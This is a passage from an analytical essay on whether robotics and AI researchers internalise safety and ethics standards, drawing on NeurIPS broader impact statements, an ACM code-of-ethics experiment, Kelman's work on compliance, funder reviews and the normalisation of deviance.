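Researchers cannot internalise a rule they have never heard of, and there is little direct evidence of which rules roboticists know. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist, and Vincent Boulanin, who works at a peace research institute, discuss guidance on misuse, such as the conversion of open-source drone software into a weapon. They note that major universities and companies have ethics boards, and that the European Commission publishes a guide to assessing a project's ethics. But they find such guidance too general, and say it seems to "remain relatively unknown within the robotics community".

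This is their impression, not a survey result. It also concerns deliberate misuse, so we can learn little from it about safety around robots. A roboticist could have memorized ISO's contact limits without ever reading the Commission's guide.

The 2011 Japanese survey of robot manufacturers comes closer to measuring knowledge of safety standards, since it found that many manufacturers had no design criteria for guards. But a manufacturer may know a standard and not use it. Similarly, Righetti and Boulanin cite a finding that most users of ROS, a popular set of open-source software for robots, recognised that they invested too little in cybersecurity.

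### Grants and review committees

Funders can influence laboratories that have no customers or inspectors. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), the Stanford political philosopher describes a pilot scheme at the university's institute for human-centred AI. Before researchers can receive a grant, experts from fields such as anthropology, medicine and philosophy examine their project in an Ethics and Society Review. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that robotics funders could likewise require applicants to assess the risks of publishing their software and designs.

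An applicant who completes such a review to get the money is complying. She would give better evidence of having accepted the standard as her own if she did a similar assessment for her next project, whose funder did not ask for one, and changed the project because of what she found. An investigator could look for this by comparing researchers who narrowly won a Stanford grant with those who never applied, though people who apply may already care more about ethics.

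Review committees leave more records than funders do, but their approvals are a poor measure of researchers' attitudes. Researchers need a biosafety committee's approval to start certain experiments, so they may seek it whether or not they accept the standards. A researcher who tells the committee about a hazard that its form does not mention, or who stops an experiment before anyone asks, would be better evidence of acceptance. A rise in reported near misses could also be a good sign, because it may mean that people have become more honest, not that the work has become more dangerous.

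### Impact statements at NeurIPS

A conference can apply a rule to thousands of researchers at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a section on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opting out, and the shortest said only "Not applicable". The results varied by subject:

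| Main subject | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theory papers contained a real statement even though the organisers had let theorists opt out, which suggests some willingness to reflect. But NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether a paper had adequately addressed its impact, so writing a few sentences was the safe choice. Length is also a crude measure of reflection, since two words may be an honest answer for a proof with no foreseeable use.

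Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much the statements discussed benefits and harms. Words related to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words related to "negative" appeared 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". They warned that this method misses benefits and harms described in other words.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the contents of 300 broader impact statements into themes. Some statements mentioned only benefits. In others, researchers discussed technical weaknesses without explaining whom they might harm, or said the effects were difficult to discuss because they depended on how people used the work. A few statements were much more specific, including one that examined the use of an algorithm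 in parole decisions.

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault ran a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. Ashurst and colleagues report that the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many saw it as a burden. But eight people (16%) had asked for outside help, and some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking it made them do.

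The conference's ethics review had a clearer effect. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. The review was therefore binding for at least some researchers, who had to change work they had already submitted. However, it affected very few researchers, and it is evidence that they complied with the standards rather than accepted them as their own.

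In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors state whether they discussed potential harms. The discussion now counts towards the page limit. The organisers added a page, but researchers may fill it with something else. This change could show whether researchers had internalised the standard, because those who had come to value the discussion should have continued it even when it used up space they wanted for results. But as Ashurst and colleagues point out, discussions are harder to track when they may appear anywhere in a paper.

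Papers can also show which careful practices researchers adopt voluntarily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals even in unusual or hostile conditions. Nine included a substantial discussion of remaining risks or limitations, and four reported results for the worst case or for deliberate attacks. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim.

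We would expect this contrast if researchers had adopted a norm that is easy to follow but not a more demanding one. Discussing limitations takes a few paragraphs, while an outside audit takes money and time, during which a competitor may publish first. But Navaie coded all ten papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and calculates that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. The measure is also somewhat unfair to new papers, which usually can't cite replications because other teams attempt them after a result is published.

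### Codes of ethics and training

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, says its code of ethics is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code influences such decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone of its culture, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

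Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. In one, they could either copy company data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. Across all 11 situations, McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not, either for students or for professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that linked to it.

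The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. On a question that divided people evenly, the code would have had to change the share giving a particular answer by roughly 35 percentage points among students, or 27 among professionals, for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Their correction for testing 11 situations made detection harder still. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that message. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

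McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Their own result suggests that giving people a document to read just before a decision is a weak way to change it, but given the earlier studies, it doesn't prove that codes are useless. Only 63 of their 168 participants already knew that the ACM had a code.

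Finnemore and Sikkink considered professions especially good at teaching their members what to value. Righetti and Boulanin report that most technical universities don't offer dedicated courses on responsible research, and that students can see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. They recommend discussing risks in core robotics courses, while students are designing a particular system.

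An exam can show that students remember a force limit, but they may have learned it only to pass. Their later work would show more, especially when they face a hazard the course did not cover. A graduate who learned to limit the force of a fixed arm and then asks how hard a walking robot would hit someone if it fell has understood the purpose of the rule.

### Limits built into equipment

A laboratory that buys a robot arm with a force limit in its controller obeys the limit without anyone deciding to. Kelman's three processes don't describe this well, because nobody has had to persuade the researchers of anything. Other built-in safeguards include software that stops a drone from entering certain areas and versions of a program that leave out its riskier functions. Manufacturers can also set conditions of use. According to Righetti and Boulanin, the American robot maker Boston Dynamics forbids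 customers to turn its general-purpose robots into weapons.

Safety limits built into a robot arm protect people even from researchers who have never read a standard. But they no longer apply when a laboratory builds its own arm or replaces the manufacturer's software, as many research groups do. A group that has accepted the limits as its own might then program similar ones itself, or buy a device to measure contact force although no inspector will ask for the readings. If it does neither, it probably followed the old limits only because they came with the machine.

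### Respected colleagues

Reich cites CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as an example of what prominent scientists can do. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring biomedical researchers together, and they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist later used CRISPR on embryos, colleagues withdrew invitations to meetings, journals refused his articles and the Chinese government imprisoned him. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Reich says that almost nobody can name an AI scientist whom colleagues have cast out for building a harmful model.

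The CRISPR case shows that biologists were willing to enforce a norm, but a scientist who obeys for fear of losing his colleagues is complying in Kelman's sense. Shunning someone whom the whole profession has condemned is also easy. A better test is whether a respected scientist's students keep her safety practices after moving to a group that does not share them. If they do, they have probably done more than imitate her.

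How a respected colleague presents a rule may affect whether researchers accept it as their own. In another experiment, Kelman played people a recording that promoted a new programme in science education. One version associated the programme with groups the listeners admired, and another explained how it would promote personal responsibility, a value they already held. Listeners who heard the explanation formed more flexible opinions that depended less on thinking about the speaker. A laboratory head may therefore have a more lasting effect by explaining how a fast robot arm can injure a trapped hand than by telling students that all the best groups use the limit.

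### When a form replaces judgement

A written requirement can lead people to do only what it says. In their NeurIPS broader impact statements, some researchers closely followed the template's four suggested bullet points. Others misunderstood the task and wrote only about reproducibility or the benefits to their own field. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that organisers should give clearer guidance and better incentives. But clearer guidance could also make it easier to comply without much thought, because a researcher who knows exactly which headings reviewers expect can simply fill them in. Explaining the purpose of the statement would be safer than adding headings.

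Stronger incentives have a similar drawback. For his doctoral research, Kelman had seventh-grade students hear a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then write essays giving their own views. He strongly encouraged one group to agree with the speaker and promised them an attractive reward. He gave another group much more freedom. The students under pressure agreed with the speaker more often in their essays, but the freer students changed their opinions more, according to questionnaires given before and after.

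The experiment studied schoolchildren writing about comics, so the effect may not be the same size among engineers testing robots. The experiment still shows why a high rate of compliance can be misleading. A funder that threatens to withdraw grants may get perfect paperwork from researchers whose opinion of the rule has hardly changed. That may be acceptable if the rule covers something an inspector can measure, such as a maximum speed. It is a bigger problem when the rule requires judgement, as a hazard analysis does, because a reviewer cannot easily tell a careful analysis from one written only to meet the requirement.

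### How deviations become normal

Researchers may also accept a rule and then gradually move away from it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles had returned safely. The engineers analysed each problem, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying, and they came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning.

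Vaughan's explanation was unsettling because most of the people involved did not knowingly break rules. They followed the official procedures for reviewing risks, and their shared idea of what was normal changed a little with each review. People can therefore internalise a deviation as thoroughly as a standard.

A robotics laboratory could drift in the same way. If entering a robot's working area while it runs carries a one in 1,000 chance of injury, a group that does so 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no injuries. Yet 100 entries without an injury are also consistent with a risk as high as about 3% per entry. The die-cast operator who died in Michigan had entered his robot's area before, and may have wrongly concluded that it was safe because he had come out unhurt.

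Early standards are especially vulnerable to this because there is no known accident to remind people of the danger. But some early standards are stricter than necessary. Until someone measures the hazard, researchers can at least relax a rule openly, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines, instead of just leaving the gate open. Others can then question their reasons.

### Rules for a harm nobody has seen

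The ACM experiment offers some evidence that knowing about a scandal influences people more than a code does. One of its situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had said they would write such software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had said they would. McNamara and colleagues calculated that a difference this large was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal.

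However, the students who knew about the Volkswagen scandal were not chosen at random. Those who followed the news may also have thought more about ethics. They may have known that the scandal cost the company billions of dollars, and so have been afraid of being caught rather than more concerned about pollution. The result supports the view that visible harm changes decisions, but it cannot show that such harm leads people to accept a rule as their own.

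Reich also thinks that professions often need a scandal before they act, and mentions the Tuskegee experiments on Black men. An early standard comes before any such scandal, so the first people who have to follow it must give up familiar ways of working because of a danger that may not exist. The most experienced of them can cite the most years without harm as evidence against it.

Newcomers have fewer habits to change. A biologist who trained after 1976 would have met the recombinant DNA guidelines while learning to run experiments, whereas many older biochemists had to change how they worked. If a rule stays in force for its first few years, researchers may therefore accept it more easily as students replace the people who resisted it. This is most likely for quick, frequent actions such as closing a gate or testing a stop button, and less likely for a rule that delays a paper by six months,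 which remains a burden for every new student.

An early standard is therefore probably harder for the first researchers to accept than for their successors, though no study here compares the two groups directly. The successors may also follow the standard only out of habit. If they never learn the reason for a rule from their teachers, they may keep following it after measurements show it is unnecessary, or fail to adapt it to a new machine.

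A crash test can show robotics researchers the danger of a robot without an accident. A student who sees from the readings that an arm would have broken a person's jaw has a reason to respect the safety limit, and she can also use the test to find out when the limit is wrong.
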